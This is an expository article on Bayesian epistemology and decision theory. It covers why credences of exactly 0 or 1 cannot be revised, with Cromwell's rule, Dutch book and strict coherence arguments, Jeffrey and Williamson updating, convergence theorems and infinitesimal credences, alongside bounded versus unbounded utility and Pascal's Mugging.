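# Probabilities of Zero and One, and Bounded versus Unbounded Utility

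## Degrees of belief, updating and expected utility

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and studies which degrees of belief are rational and how evidence should change them. Expected utility theory is the matching account of choice, on which the best option is the one whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Philosophers, economists and statisticians combine the two into a model of an ideally rational agent, where an "agent" is anyone or anything that has beliefs and preferences and chooses between options.

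Theorists disagree about a question in each half of the model. In the theory of belief, they dispute whether a rational agent may ever be completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also dispute whether the theory of choice must set limits on how good and how bad an outcome can be.

### Credences and the probability axioms

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, measured as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. To calculate with credences, theorists begin with a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual, and treat a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. For one roll of a die, the proposition "the result is odd" is the set {1, 3, 5}.

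Most Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them in a standard form:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A tautology is a sentence that is true by its logical form alone, such as "either it will rain or it will not". Since "A or not-A" is a tautology, and A and not-A cannot both be true, P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), so a contradiction has probability 0 and no sentence has a probability above 1. If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B is true in every possibility where A is true and perhaps in others.

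The second axiom has weaker and stronger versions. Some authors apply it only to the tautologies of elementary logic, others to every logical truth, and others to every necessary truth, which would include "nothing is both red and green all over". Every version requires credence 1 in some claims. The axioms neither require nor forbid credence 1 in a contingent claim, one whose truth depends on how the world is. An agent who gives credence 1 to a coin's landing heads and 0 to its landing tails violates none of the three axioms.

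The third axiom covers two propositions at a time and, applied repeatedly, any finite number. Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who gave probability theory its modern axioms, extended it to infinite lists, a condition called countable additivity. If a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, the chances of stopping on the first, second and third tosses are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on, and countable additivity lets one add the whole series to get 1. Kolmogorov regarded infinite probability spaces as idealized models and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, admitted that his restriction to countably additive ones was arbitrary.

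### Learning from evidence

The conditional probability of A given B is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The probability that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The ratio is undefined when the condition has probability 0, because it would require dividing by zero.

Bayes' theorem takes one more line. By the ratio formula, P(H and E) equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives

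P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before learning E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E if H is true. The left side is the posterior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an example in which someone rolls a die out of sight. A bell then rings with probability 20% if the die shows 1, and 10% if it shows anything else. The prior probability of a 1 is 1/6, or about 17%. The overall probability of the bell ringing is (1/6 × 0.2) + (5/6 × 0.1) = 7/60. If the bell rings, the posterior probability of a 1 is therefore (1/6 × 0.2) / (7/60) = 2/7, or about 29%.

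The arithmetic so far concerns one set of credences. Conditionalization is the further rule that an agent who learns E and nothing else should adopt the old conditional probability of H given E as the new credence in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. First, the agent sets to zero the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, here all those in which the bell stays silent. This leaves "1 and bell" at 2/60 and five others ("2 and bell" and so on) at 1/60 each, for a total of 7/60. Then the agent multiplies these credences by 60/7 so that they add up to 1 again, which gives 2/7 for a result of 1 and 1/7 for each other face. Their ratios stay the same because the agent multiplies them all by the same factor. The agent's credence in the evidence is now exactly 1, because the agent has discarded every possibility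 in which it was false.

The same update is quicker to calculate with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. The prior odds on a 1 are 1:5. The bell is twice as likely if the die shows 1 as if it doesn't, so the odds double to 2:5, which is a probability of 2/7 again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On a scale of decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds), a claim with probability 0.0001 is at about −40. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20, giving −20, or a probability of about 0.01. Every credence strictly between 0 and 1 has a finite value on this scale, while 0 and 1 are at minus and plus infinity.

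### Coherence and the sure loss

The best-known argument that credences should obey the axioms is based on betting. Suppose that an agent with credence 0.75 in A is willing to pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and likewise for other credences. If the agent also has credence 0.30 in not-A, the two credences add up to more than 1, which violates the axioms. The agent will pay $75 for a ticket on A and $30 for a ticket on not-A, $105 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent gets back $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. A set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

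Other violations of the axioms also expose an agent to a sure loss. If an agent's credence in "it will rain or it will not" is only 0.9, a bookmaker can buy from the agent, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if that sentence is true. Since the sentence must be true, the agent loses 10 cents. The general theorem is that any set of betting odds that violates the axioms allows a Dutch book. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved the converse, that if the odds satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who developed the argument in the 1930s, called credences "coherent" if they are safe from a Dutch book. In this basic sense, credences are coherent exactly when they obey the axioms.

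The argument is better read as showing that the agent is inconsistent than as a warning about losing money. This is close to what de Finetti, and Frank Ramsey before him, had in mind. Holding the tickets on both A and not-A is the same as holding $100, but the agent prices them at $105. As a warning about money, the argument is weaker, because an agent can decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek has also pointed out that the same incoherent odds allow a guaranteed *win* if someone takes the bets the other way round. Another argument appeals to accuracy and does not depend on betting. James Joyce argued in 1998 that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that are closer to the truth however things turn out.

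One proposed addition to the probability axioms is that coherent credences in contingent propositions must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Bayesians are divided over this requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Prospects and utility

Turning from belief to choice, a prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. (Economists often say "lottery" or "gamble".) A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a prospect X is the probability-weighted sum

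EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

taken over all the outcomes o that X might have.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The recommendation therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which raises the question of where those sizes come from.

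In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences between gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a utility scale, we ask what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, the traveller would find exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the answer is 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. A scale from 1 to 5 would work equally well, with Bangkok at 4.

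This method works only if the traveller's preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
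- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, the agent ranks prospects as if by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

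Each of the axioms can be disputed. The economist Maurice Allais's paradox is a famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Holding both preferences violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each.

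Continuity seems to hold even when one outcome is death, since people cross the road to pick up a $10 bill and so accept a minute risk of being run over. The axiom strikes some people as false in such cases because they think no chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for $10. It will matter a good deal because it limits how much any single outcome can dominate the ranking of gambles.

For von Neumann and Morgenstern, utilities are numbers that summarize which gambles an agent prefers. Utility in this sense is neither money nor pleasure. Daniel Bernoulli noticed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so, because the same sums have different utilities for the two men. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians did use "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and this older meaning still causes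 confusion. An agent's preferences need not be selfish, and it may assign high utility to a stranger's rescue.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite utility

The theorem just described assumes a finite number of outcomes, so there is always a highest and a lowest utility. Whether utility is bounded becomes a question only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, for example when a life might contain any number of happy days.

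Utility is bounded if the utility of every possible outcome lies between two fixed finite numbers. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) states the condition formally as there being some real number M such that the absolute value of every outcome's utility is less than M. Utility is unbounded if no such M exists, which means there is no finite limit on how good outcomes can be, on how bad they can be, or both.

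Suppose each outcome consists of n happy days. The utility function u(n) = n is unbounded. The function v(n) = n/(n + 10,000) is bounded because it stays below 1 for every n. It gives 10,000 days a utility of 0.5, 90,000 days 0.9 and 990,000 days 0.99. More days are always better on v, so a bound does not require a best possible outcome. Diminishing returns do not guarantee a bound either. A logarithmic function adds the same amount each time the number of days doubles, so each extra day adds less than the one before, but total utility eventually exceeds any given level.

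Utilities represent preferences between gambles, so u and v lead to different choices. Under v, a certain 10,000 happy days is better than a 40% chance of any longer stretch, because that chance always contributes less than 0.4 to expected utility. Under u, a long enough stretch makes up for any reduction in the odds, so a one-in-a-million chance of more than ten billion days is better than the certain 10,000. Changing the unit of utility cannot turn one set of preferences into the other. Multiplying v by a million, for example, raises its ceiling to a million but leaves every preference unchanged.

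Unbounded utility is also different from infinite utility. The function u gives every outcome a finite value, with no upper limit on those values, whereas infinite utility means that a single outcome has infinite value. Pascal's Wager is an example. Blaise Pascal argued that the chance of an infinitely good afterlife makes it rational to wager on God's existence. Any positive fraction of infinity is still infinity, so in a naive calculation a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven has the same expected utility as an even chance. With any finite prize, a low enough probability makes the expected utility negligible. Unbounded utility can still produce an infinite expected utility when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as in the St. Petersburg game, where every prize is finite but the expected payoff is infinite.

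### Where the two questions meet

The first question is whether a coherent agent may give any claim a credence of exactly 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised using 0 only for logical falsehoods and 1 only for logical truths, a principle known as Cromwell's rule. Yudkowsky goes further and would like a probability theory without absolute certainty of any kind. The second question is whether a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

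Pascal's Mugging brings them together. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. The story is almost certainly false, but an agent who rules nothing out gives it some credence, perhaps one in a quadrillion. If utility is u(n) = n, the promise is then worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, probably more than the money. If the agent still hesitates, the stranger can promise ten times as much, which improves the offer unless the agent's credence falls by at least a factor of ten. With the bounded function v, no promise of this kind can be worth more than one quadrillionth of a unit at that credence. If the agent's credence in the stranger's powers is exactly 0, the promise is worth nothing, however large it is.

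## Why a probability of exactly 0 or 1 never changes

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis H a credence of 0 and then learns E, a piece of evidence that had a credence above 0. The conjunction "H and E" entails H, so it cannot be more probable than H, and its probability is also 0. The ratio formula then gives

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

It makes no difference what E is or how strongly it seems to favour H. The result for 1 follows because if P(H) = 1, then P(not-H) = 0, so P(not-H | E) = 0 and P(H | E) = 1.

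Draper, in *STAT 131*, sets both derivations as a quiz for statistics students, using the example of a PCR test for a patient who may have COVID-19. A doctor who starts with a credence of 0 that the patient is infected still has a credence of 0 after a positive result. A second test doesn't change this, because the posterior from the first test is the prior for the second. Conditionalization deletes some possibilities and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, and any multiple of 0 is 0.

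The derivation works only if P(E) is above 0. An agent who gives H a credence of 0 must also give a credence of 0 to any evidence that could occur only if H were true. If the agent observes such evidence anyway, the ratio is undefined and conditionalization yields no new credence. Usually, though, the evidence could have another cause, such as a laboratory error or a hoax, and the agent becomes more confident in that explanation instead.

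### Green cheese, with numbers

In a

 passage from the textbook *Making Decisions*, quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Dennis Lindley advises a decision-maker to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", even if it is only one in a million. If the probability were zero, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change the decision-maker's mind.

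Suppose each astronaut's report is 100 times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it isn't, and the reports are independent of each other in either case. Each report then multiplies the odds that the moon is cheese by 100.

| Reports | Odds on cheese | Probability | Decibels | Probability from a prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999,999 | 0.000001 | −60 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 : 999,999 | 0.0001 | −40 | 0 |
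| 2 | 10,000 : 999,999 | 0.0099 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 : 999,999 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 : 999,999 | 0.99 | 20 | 0 |

Three reports bring the million-to-one claim to even odds, and a fourth makes it 99% probable.

This result depends on the reports being independent. Suppose the agent also gives a credence of 1 in 10,000 to a hoax in which every astronaut is sure to report cheese. More reports of the same kind cannot distinguish the hoax from real cheese, and the hoax started out a hundred times more probable than cheese, so the credence in cheese never gets much above 1%. To raise it further, the agent would need different evidence, such as a sample to test at home. An agent with the same credence in the hoax but a prior of 0 in cheese would conclude from the reports that the hoax is almost certainly real. If a home test then favoured cheese, this agent would move towards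 some further explanation, such as a tampered sample.

The decibel column shows each update as an addition of 20. A prior of 0 is minus infinity decibels, and adding 20 to that has no effect. Six reports take the claim from −60 to +60, which leaves a doubt of one in a million, and twelve take it to +180, but no finite number of reports like these takes it to plus infinity. A single report could do so only if its likelihood ratio were infinite, meaning that the report would have probability 0 if the moon were not cheese. An agent who assigns that 0 is already certain that no astronaut would make such a report falsely, so its certainty about the moon would come from that earlier certainty.

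### Cromwell's rule and its limits

In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) presents Cromwell's rule as an optional addition to the first rule of probability. The basic rule keeps p(A | B) between 0 and 1 and sets p(A | A) at 1. Cromwell's rule adds that p(A | B) equals 1 *only* if A is a logical consequence of B. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* gives a slightly different wording, taken from another of Lindley's books, which reserves 1 for what logic can prove true and 0 for what it can prove false. The two versions differ on a logical truth that nobody has yet proved. Yudkowsky would drop the exemption for logical truths and not assign probability 1 even to statements of arithmetic.

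The name comes from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote in 1650 to the leaders of the Church of Scotland. The Church supported the return of Charles II and believed it was acting on the Word of God. Cromwell asked its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

The derivation is a theorem about updating, and it does not make a credence of 0 or 1 in a contingent claim incoherent. An agent who is certain that a coin will land heads breaks no axiom and so is safe from a Dutch book. The problem appears only when the agent learns. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who called such a credence "tantamount to a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what". Tang also mentions a related reason for the rule, that credence ought to match the strength of the evidence. On this view, full credence requires incontrovertible evidence, which nobody has for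 a claim that might be false.

As an argument about learning, this is strong but limited. A misplaced 0 harms an agent only if the hypothesis is true and evidence for it turns up, though the agent can't know beforehand which zeros are harmless. A positive credence also doesn't guarantee an open mind in practice. Cromwell's rule forbids a prior of exactly 0 but sets no minimum above it, so it allows a prior of 10^−1000. At 20 decibels a report, an agent with that prior would need reports from 500 astronauts to reach even odds.

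The derivation also depends on defining conditional probability as a ratio. Some philosophers, including Hájek, treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that P(H | E) can have a value even when P(E) = 0. Tang points out that conditionalization could then lower a credence of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Michael Rescorla, who uses a more general form of conditionalization to cover evidence with a prior of zero. These methods help only with evidence that had credence 0, because the ratio formula still holds for all other evidence. An agent certain that the moon is rock might give up that belief after seeing something it had given no chance, but could not do so after hearing reports from three astronauts if it had merely thought those reports unlikely.

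### Strict coherence

Some theorists have wanted a stronger result, that assigning 0 or 1 to a contingent proposition is a fault in an agent's credences at a single time, before any evidence comes in. In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny offered an argument from betting. They required betting prices to rule out both Dutch books, which are sure to lose, and any other set of bets that might lose and cannot win. Prices that meet this requirement are strictly coherent.

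Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna show in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* how a price of 0 fails the test. A bookmaker who gives away a ticket on a possible event must pay out if the event occurs and receives nothing if it doesn't, so the bookmaker can lose but cannot gain. An agent with a credence of 1 in a claim also risks a loss with no chance of a gain, because it will pay £100 for a ticket that returns £100 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.

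Shimony used this kind of bet to show that strict coherence requires regularity, that is, a credence above zero in every possible proposition. Kemeny proved the converse. His proof uses the fact that any finite set of bets at an agent's own prices has an expected value of 0 by the agent's own credences. If the agent gives every possibility positive credence, a set of bets that lost money in some possibility and made money in none would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists. The theorem covers finite sets of possibilities, and infinite sets raise further problems.

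The argument also applies when an agent's credences imply a zero that the agent has never stated. For example, an agent might have credence 0.5 in both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will rain and be hot tomorrow", but not have assigned any credence to "it will rain and not be hot". Probability theory then requires the missing credence to be exactly 0. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives the bets for a case of this form. The agent sells, for £5, a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and buys, for £5, a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and is hot. The two payments cancel if it rains and is hot, and neither ticket pays if it stays dry, but the agent loses £10 if it rains and is not hot. The paper also proves that such a set of bets exists whenever an agent's credences cannot be extended to a regular set.

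The bets depend on the premise that an agent with credence p in a claim may pay p times the prize for a ticket on it. An agent with a credence of 0 may therefore give the ticket away, but it doesn't have to, because keeping the ticket also has an expected value of 0. The agent could break ties between options of equal expected value by never taking one that does worse than another in some possibility and better in none. It would then keep its credence of 0 and never give the ticket away. A defender of strict coherence can reply that an agent who takes this precaution evidently doesn't regard the possibility as worth nothing. That is a fair point about what a credence of 0 ought to mean, but it goes beyond the betting argument.

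In the ordinary Dutch book argument, an agent with incoherent credences can work out by logic alone that its bets will lose. This argument also differs in that an agent that assigns 0 to a contingent proposition can see only that its bets would lose in a case to which it gives no credence. That prospect would trouble the agent only if it already thought that possibilities with probability zero matter, and an agent that thinks so is close to accepting regularity.

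Tang also finds a hidden premise. An agent can lose a bet on a claim only if the claim could be false while the agent is betting on it. I might never have existed, so my existence is contingent, but I cannot lose a bet that I exist. An omniscient being could not lose a bet on anything it was certain of. Tang concludes that strict coherence supports only a weaker requirement, on which an agent may give a claim credence 1 only if it is a priori impossible (ruled out independently of experience) for the agent to do so and be wrong. This permits certainty about one's own existence but still rules out certainty that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. It would also rule out certainty that the moon is made of rock, so the amendment barely weakens Cromwell's rule in ordinary cases.

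Flaminio and colleagues report that de Finetti was not persuaded by the stricter version of coherence. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek argues that it is untenable because regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. The argument from learning is stronger than the betting argument because it requires only the definition of conditional probability and a wish to be able to correct mistakes.

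### When the evidence itself becomes certain

Conditionalization creates the certainties that Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent. In the example of the die, the agent who hears the bell becomes certain that it rang. If someone later plays a recording on which the sound is plainly a telephone, the agent can doubt the recording or suppose that there were two sounds, but it cannot doubt that the bell rang. An agent who starts with no contingent certainties acquires one with its first observation and more with each later observation. It also stops being strictly coherent, because it would now accept a bet in which it loses any sum if the bell did not ring and gains nothing if it did.

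Lindley's formula technically allows this, because the rule concerns p(A | B), where B is what the agent knows or assumes. Once B includes the bell ringing, "the bell rang" follows logically from B. But the agent still can't retract the observation.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's answer was that experience need not make anything certain. A noise half heard through a wall might raise the credence in the bell to 0.8 and leave it there. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be a partition, a list of propositions exactly one of which is true, and suppose that experience changes the agent's credences in these from P₁ to P₂. Jeffrey's rule for any other proposition A is

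P₂(A) = Σ P₁(A | Eᵢ) × P₂(Eᵢ).

The agent works out what its credence in A would be given each member of the partition, and averages these using the new weights.

For the die, the partition is "bell" and "no bell". The old conditional probability of a 1 given the bell was 2/7, or 0.286. Given silence, it was (1/6 × 0.8) / (53/60) = 8/53, or 0.151. With a credence of 0.8 in the bell, the new credence in a 1 is

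(0.8 × 0.286) + (0.2 × 0.151) = 0.259.

This lies between the original 17% and the 29% that follows from certainty about the bell. Now suppose a neighbour mentions a telephone, and the agent's credence in the bell drops to 0.1. The same rule gives (0.1 × 0.286) + (0.9 × 0.151) = 0.164, slightly below the agent's original credence. The effect of the observation has been reversed, which could never have happened after ordinary conditionalization. If the new credence in the bell is exactly 1, one term drops out of the sum and Jeffrey's rule is the same as conditionalization.

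Jeffrey's rule cannot raise a credence that is already 0. If P₁(A) = 0, then P₁(A | Eᵢ) = 0 for every Eᵢ that had a positive credence, so the weighted average of these values is also 0. A half-heard report that the moon is made of green cheese therefore has no more effect on a credence of 0 than a clear report does. If some Eᵢ had a credence of 0 and experience raised it, P₁(A | Eᵢ) would be undefined and the rule could not be applied. An agent who follows the rule can therefore avoid acquiring new certainties but cannot lose any that it had at the start.

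Critics also object that the rule takes the figure of 0.8 as given, without specifying how a noise through a wall should produce it. Another objection is that the rule keeps the conditional probabilities fixed while the credences in the partition change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several authors think this makes belief unreasonably rigid, and Jeffrey did not treat it as a strict requirement. That leaves open when it is reasonable to keep the conditional probabilities fixed.

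Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), accepts that evidence has probability 1 and denies that it must keep it. For Williamson, a person's evidence is everything that the person knows, and people can lose knowledge, by forgetting or because later discoveries undermine it. The probabilities come from a fixed initial prior P₀, and at any time t

P_t(H) = P₀(H | K_t),

where K_t is the total evidence at t. The agent does not update yesterday's credences. It goes back to P₀ each time and conditionalizes on all the evidence it has now. As long as evidence only accumulates, the results match those of step-by-step conditionalization. They differ when something drops out of K_t, because the next calculation simply leaves it out.

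Suppose I put one red ball and one black ball into a bag and know that I did, so "There is a black ball in the bag" has probability 1. I draw a ball twenty times, replacing it each time, and it is always red. With both balls in the bag, the chance of this is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. At some point it is no longer plausible that I *know* the black ball is there. My evidence is then only the twenty draws and my apparent memory of putting the black ball in. If P₀ gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a memory is wrong and the bag holds only red, the odds on the black ball are now 999 to about 1,050,000, a probability of about 0.1%. A strict conditionalizer who started with credence 1 in the black ball would still have credence 1 after a million red draws.

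One problem with this approach is that the probability calculus doesn't determine when a piece of evidence has lapsed. That takes a theory of knowledge, and people can be wrong about what they know. Another problem is that the approach gives ordinary knowledge probability 1. If a historian knows that no asteroid struck in 400 BCE, to use Tang's example, then on Williamson's view that claim is as probable as a tautology, and by the usual link between credence and betting the historian should stake a house on it to win a penny. Tang, discussing a form of regularity that permits credence 1 in anything known, objects that the evidence for such a claim is hardly incontrovertible. Williamson can reply by loosening the link between probability and betting, but Bayesian decision theory relies on that link.

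William Harper and Isaac Levi, two other Bayesians, each proposed axioms for withdrawing certainties. Theorists later reinterpreted these as the standard axioms for changing all-or-nothing beliefs, as Lin (2022) describes in *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*.

Neither Williamson's method nor Jeffrey's can raise a probability that starts at zero. If P₀(H) = 0, then P₀(H | K) = 0 for every body of evidence K with a positive prior, so dropping items from K makes no difference. Cromwell's rule therefore matters most for the initial prior, since Williamson's method can undo a mistaken certainty acquired from experience and Jeffrey's can avoid one.

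### Convergence and its exceptions

Bayesians often answer the complaint that priors are subjective by arguing that opinions converge. Lindley writes that scientists begin with different opinions and that, under the usual circumstances, their views come together as data accumulate. On this account, what looks like objectivity is agreement among scientists.

A prior of zero can prevent that consensus. Suppose three agents hear the same six astronauts and conditionalize correctly on that evidence, starting with priors of one in a million, one half and zero for the green cheese hypothesis. The first agent ends at 0.999999 and the second even closer to 1, so they nearly agree. The third stays at 0. The first and third agents' probabilities differed by only one in a million at the start, but they differ by 0.999999 at the end.

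David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if agents agree about which events have probability zero, and their credences are countably additive, each agent is certain in advance that their forecasts of future observations will merge as they share more evidence. Without that agreement, there is no such guarantee.

The standard result about convergence to the truth, as distinct from agreement between agents, comes from the mathematician Joseph Doob. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Deceptive Credences* with an endless series of coin flips. An agent with countably additive credences conditionalizes after each flip. Let H be any hypothesis about the whole infinite sequence that is definable, in a broad sense, from its finite stretches. By Doob's theorem, the agent's credence in H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false, except on a set of sequences to which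 the agent initially gave probability 0.

There are no exceptions for a hypothesis about the first ten flips, since the agent knows the answer after ten flips. Exceptions arise with hypotheses that no finite number of flips can settle. Gong and colleagues take H to be the claim that the proportion of heads converges to a limit. Many agents regard the order of the flips as irrelevant, so that any two runs of the same finite length with the same number of heads are equally probable. Such an agent must give H a prior of 1. But H is false if the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, doubling the block each time, because the proportion of heads then swings between about one third and two thirds forever. An agent of this kind who gave every finite run a positive credence could conditionalize on each of these flips and would remain certain throughout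 that the proportion would converge.

Gong and colleagues call a sequence "deceptive" if it leads the agent to certainty in a falsehood. They point out that, to the agent, this certainty feels the same as certainty that tracks the truth. They also generalize the example by proving that if an agent gives every finite run of flips a positive credence and gives a hypothesis a prior of 1, then every sequence on which that hypothesis is false is deceptive. The proof applies the derivation at the start of this section to each flip in turn.

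The agent can set these exceptions aside because it gives them probability 0, but this reassures only someone who already trusts the agent's assignments of probability 0. Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that this amounts to arrogance built into the mathematics, because the agent must be certain that it will find the truth even where the sequences on which it fails are topologically typical. Adam Elga replied that the theorem requires countable additivity, and that an agent who gives up this axiom can assign a positive probability to its own failure. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart built on this reply and described a class of credences they called reasonably modest.

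Gong and colleagues doubt that the agent's modesty makes much difference. If every sequence of coin tosses leads either to the truth or to deception, the agent's credence in H approaches 0 or 1 whichever sequence occurs, and its decisions about H follow that credence. An agent that initially admitted a 30% chance of being deceived ends up betting as heavily as one that put the chance at zero.

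## Possible events that seem to require probability zero

Doob's theorem allows for coin sequences on which an agent fails to converge to the truth. These sequences are all possible, yet the agent gives the set of them probability 0. Regularity forbids this because it requires a credence above zero in every possible proposition.

The regularity requirement depends on what "possible" means. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, counts a proposition as possible for an agent if the agent has not ruled it out. An agent who has heard a bell can then be certain that it rang without violating regularity, because hearing it ruled out the alternatives. Other writers mean logically or metaphysically possible, which brings regularity close to Cromwell's rule. The cases below cause trouble on either reading, because the events in them are logically possible and no evidence has excluded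 them.

If there are finitely many possibilities, an agent can always give each of them nonzero credence, but difficulties arise when there are infinitely many.

### A dart thrown at a line

Suppose an ideally sharp dart lands somewhere on the interval from 0 to 1, and the probability that it lands in any stretch equals the length of that stretch. The probability that it lands exactly on 0.5 can't be more than the probability that it lands between 0.49 and 0.51, which is 0.02. Shorter and shorter stretches around 0.5 rule out every positive real number in the same way, so the probability must be 0 if it is a real number. The same is true of every other point, so wherever the dart lands, it hits a point that it had probability 0 of hitting.

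An agent cannot avoid such zeros by favouring some parts of the line over others. In any collection of disjoint events, meaning that no two of them can happen together, at most n can have a probability above 1/(n + 1), because n + 1 such events would have a total probability above 1. So a list of the events with a probability above 1/2 has at most one entry, a list of those above 1/3 has at most two, and so on. Every positive number is above 1/(n + 1) for some n, so every event with a positive probability appears in one of these finite lists. Going through the lists in order, one can number all these events 1, 2, 3 and so on, which means there are only countably many of them. Georg Cantor proved that there are too many points between 0 and 1 to number in this way. Hence all but countably many points have probability 0, however the agent distributes its credence.

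An agent can give a credence of 0 to most points on a line, as this proof requires, and still give a positive credence to ordinary hypotheses, such as the one about green cheese. There are only countably many finite strings of letters, so an agent could give a positive credence to every hypothesis that anyone could write down, using shares such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

Easwaran argues that a theory of credence should cover any agent who could rationally have credences about infinitely precise points, even if nobody actually has them because no instrument could detect exactly where the dart landed. The problem also arises without precise measurement. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2^n for every n, because that is the probability of heads on the first n tosses. No positive real number is that small, so if the probability is a real number,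 it must be zero. By symmetry, the same holds for every other infinite sequence of tosses, yet some sequence must occur.

Another option is to treat such events as impossible for all practical purposes. Wenmackers (2024) considers this in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures* but finds it odd to have to blur the line between the possible and the impossible even in pure theory. She points out that an infinitely long future will typically have a prior probability of zero, although it could become actual.

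### Infinitesimal credences

In 1980 the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms each proposed to preserve regularity by letting credences take hyperreal values. The hyperreals, which the logician Abraham Robinson constructed in the 1960s, extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. An agent could then give an infinitesimal credence to each point on the line.

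*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) explains a standard construction in which each hyperreal is represented by infinite sequences of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is always large. For every other set, one must consistently declare either the set or its complement large, and a full set of these choices is called a free ultrafilter. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents the number 5, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, ω, and the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents the infinitesimal 1/ω. This infinitesimal is greater than 0 because every term of its sequence is, and it is smaller than any positive real number because the terms eventually stay below that number (below 0.001, for example, from the 1,001st term on).

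The probability that the coin lands tails at least once is 1/2 for one toss, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. On the standard theory, the limit of this sequence is 1. Ord's hyperreal value is 1 − 1/2^ω, which leaves an infinitesimal chance of 1/2^ω that the coin never lands tails.

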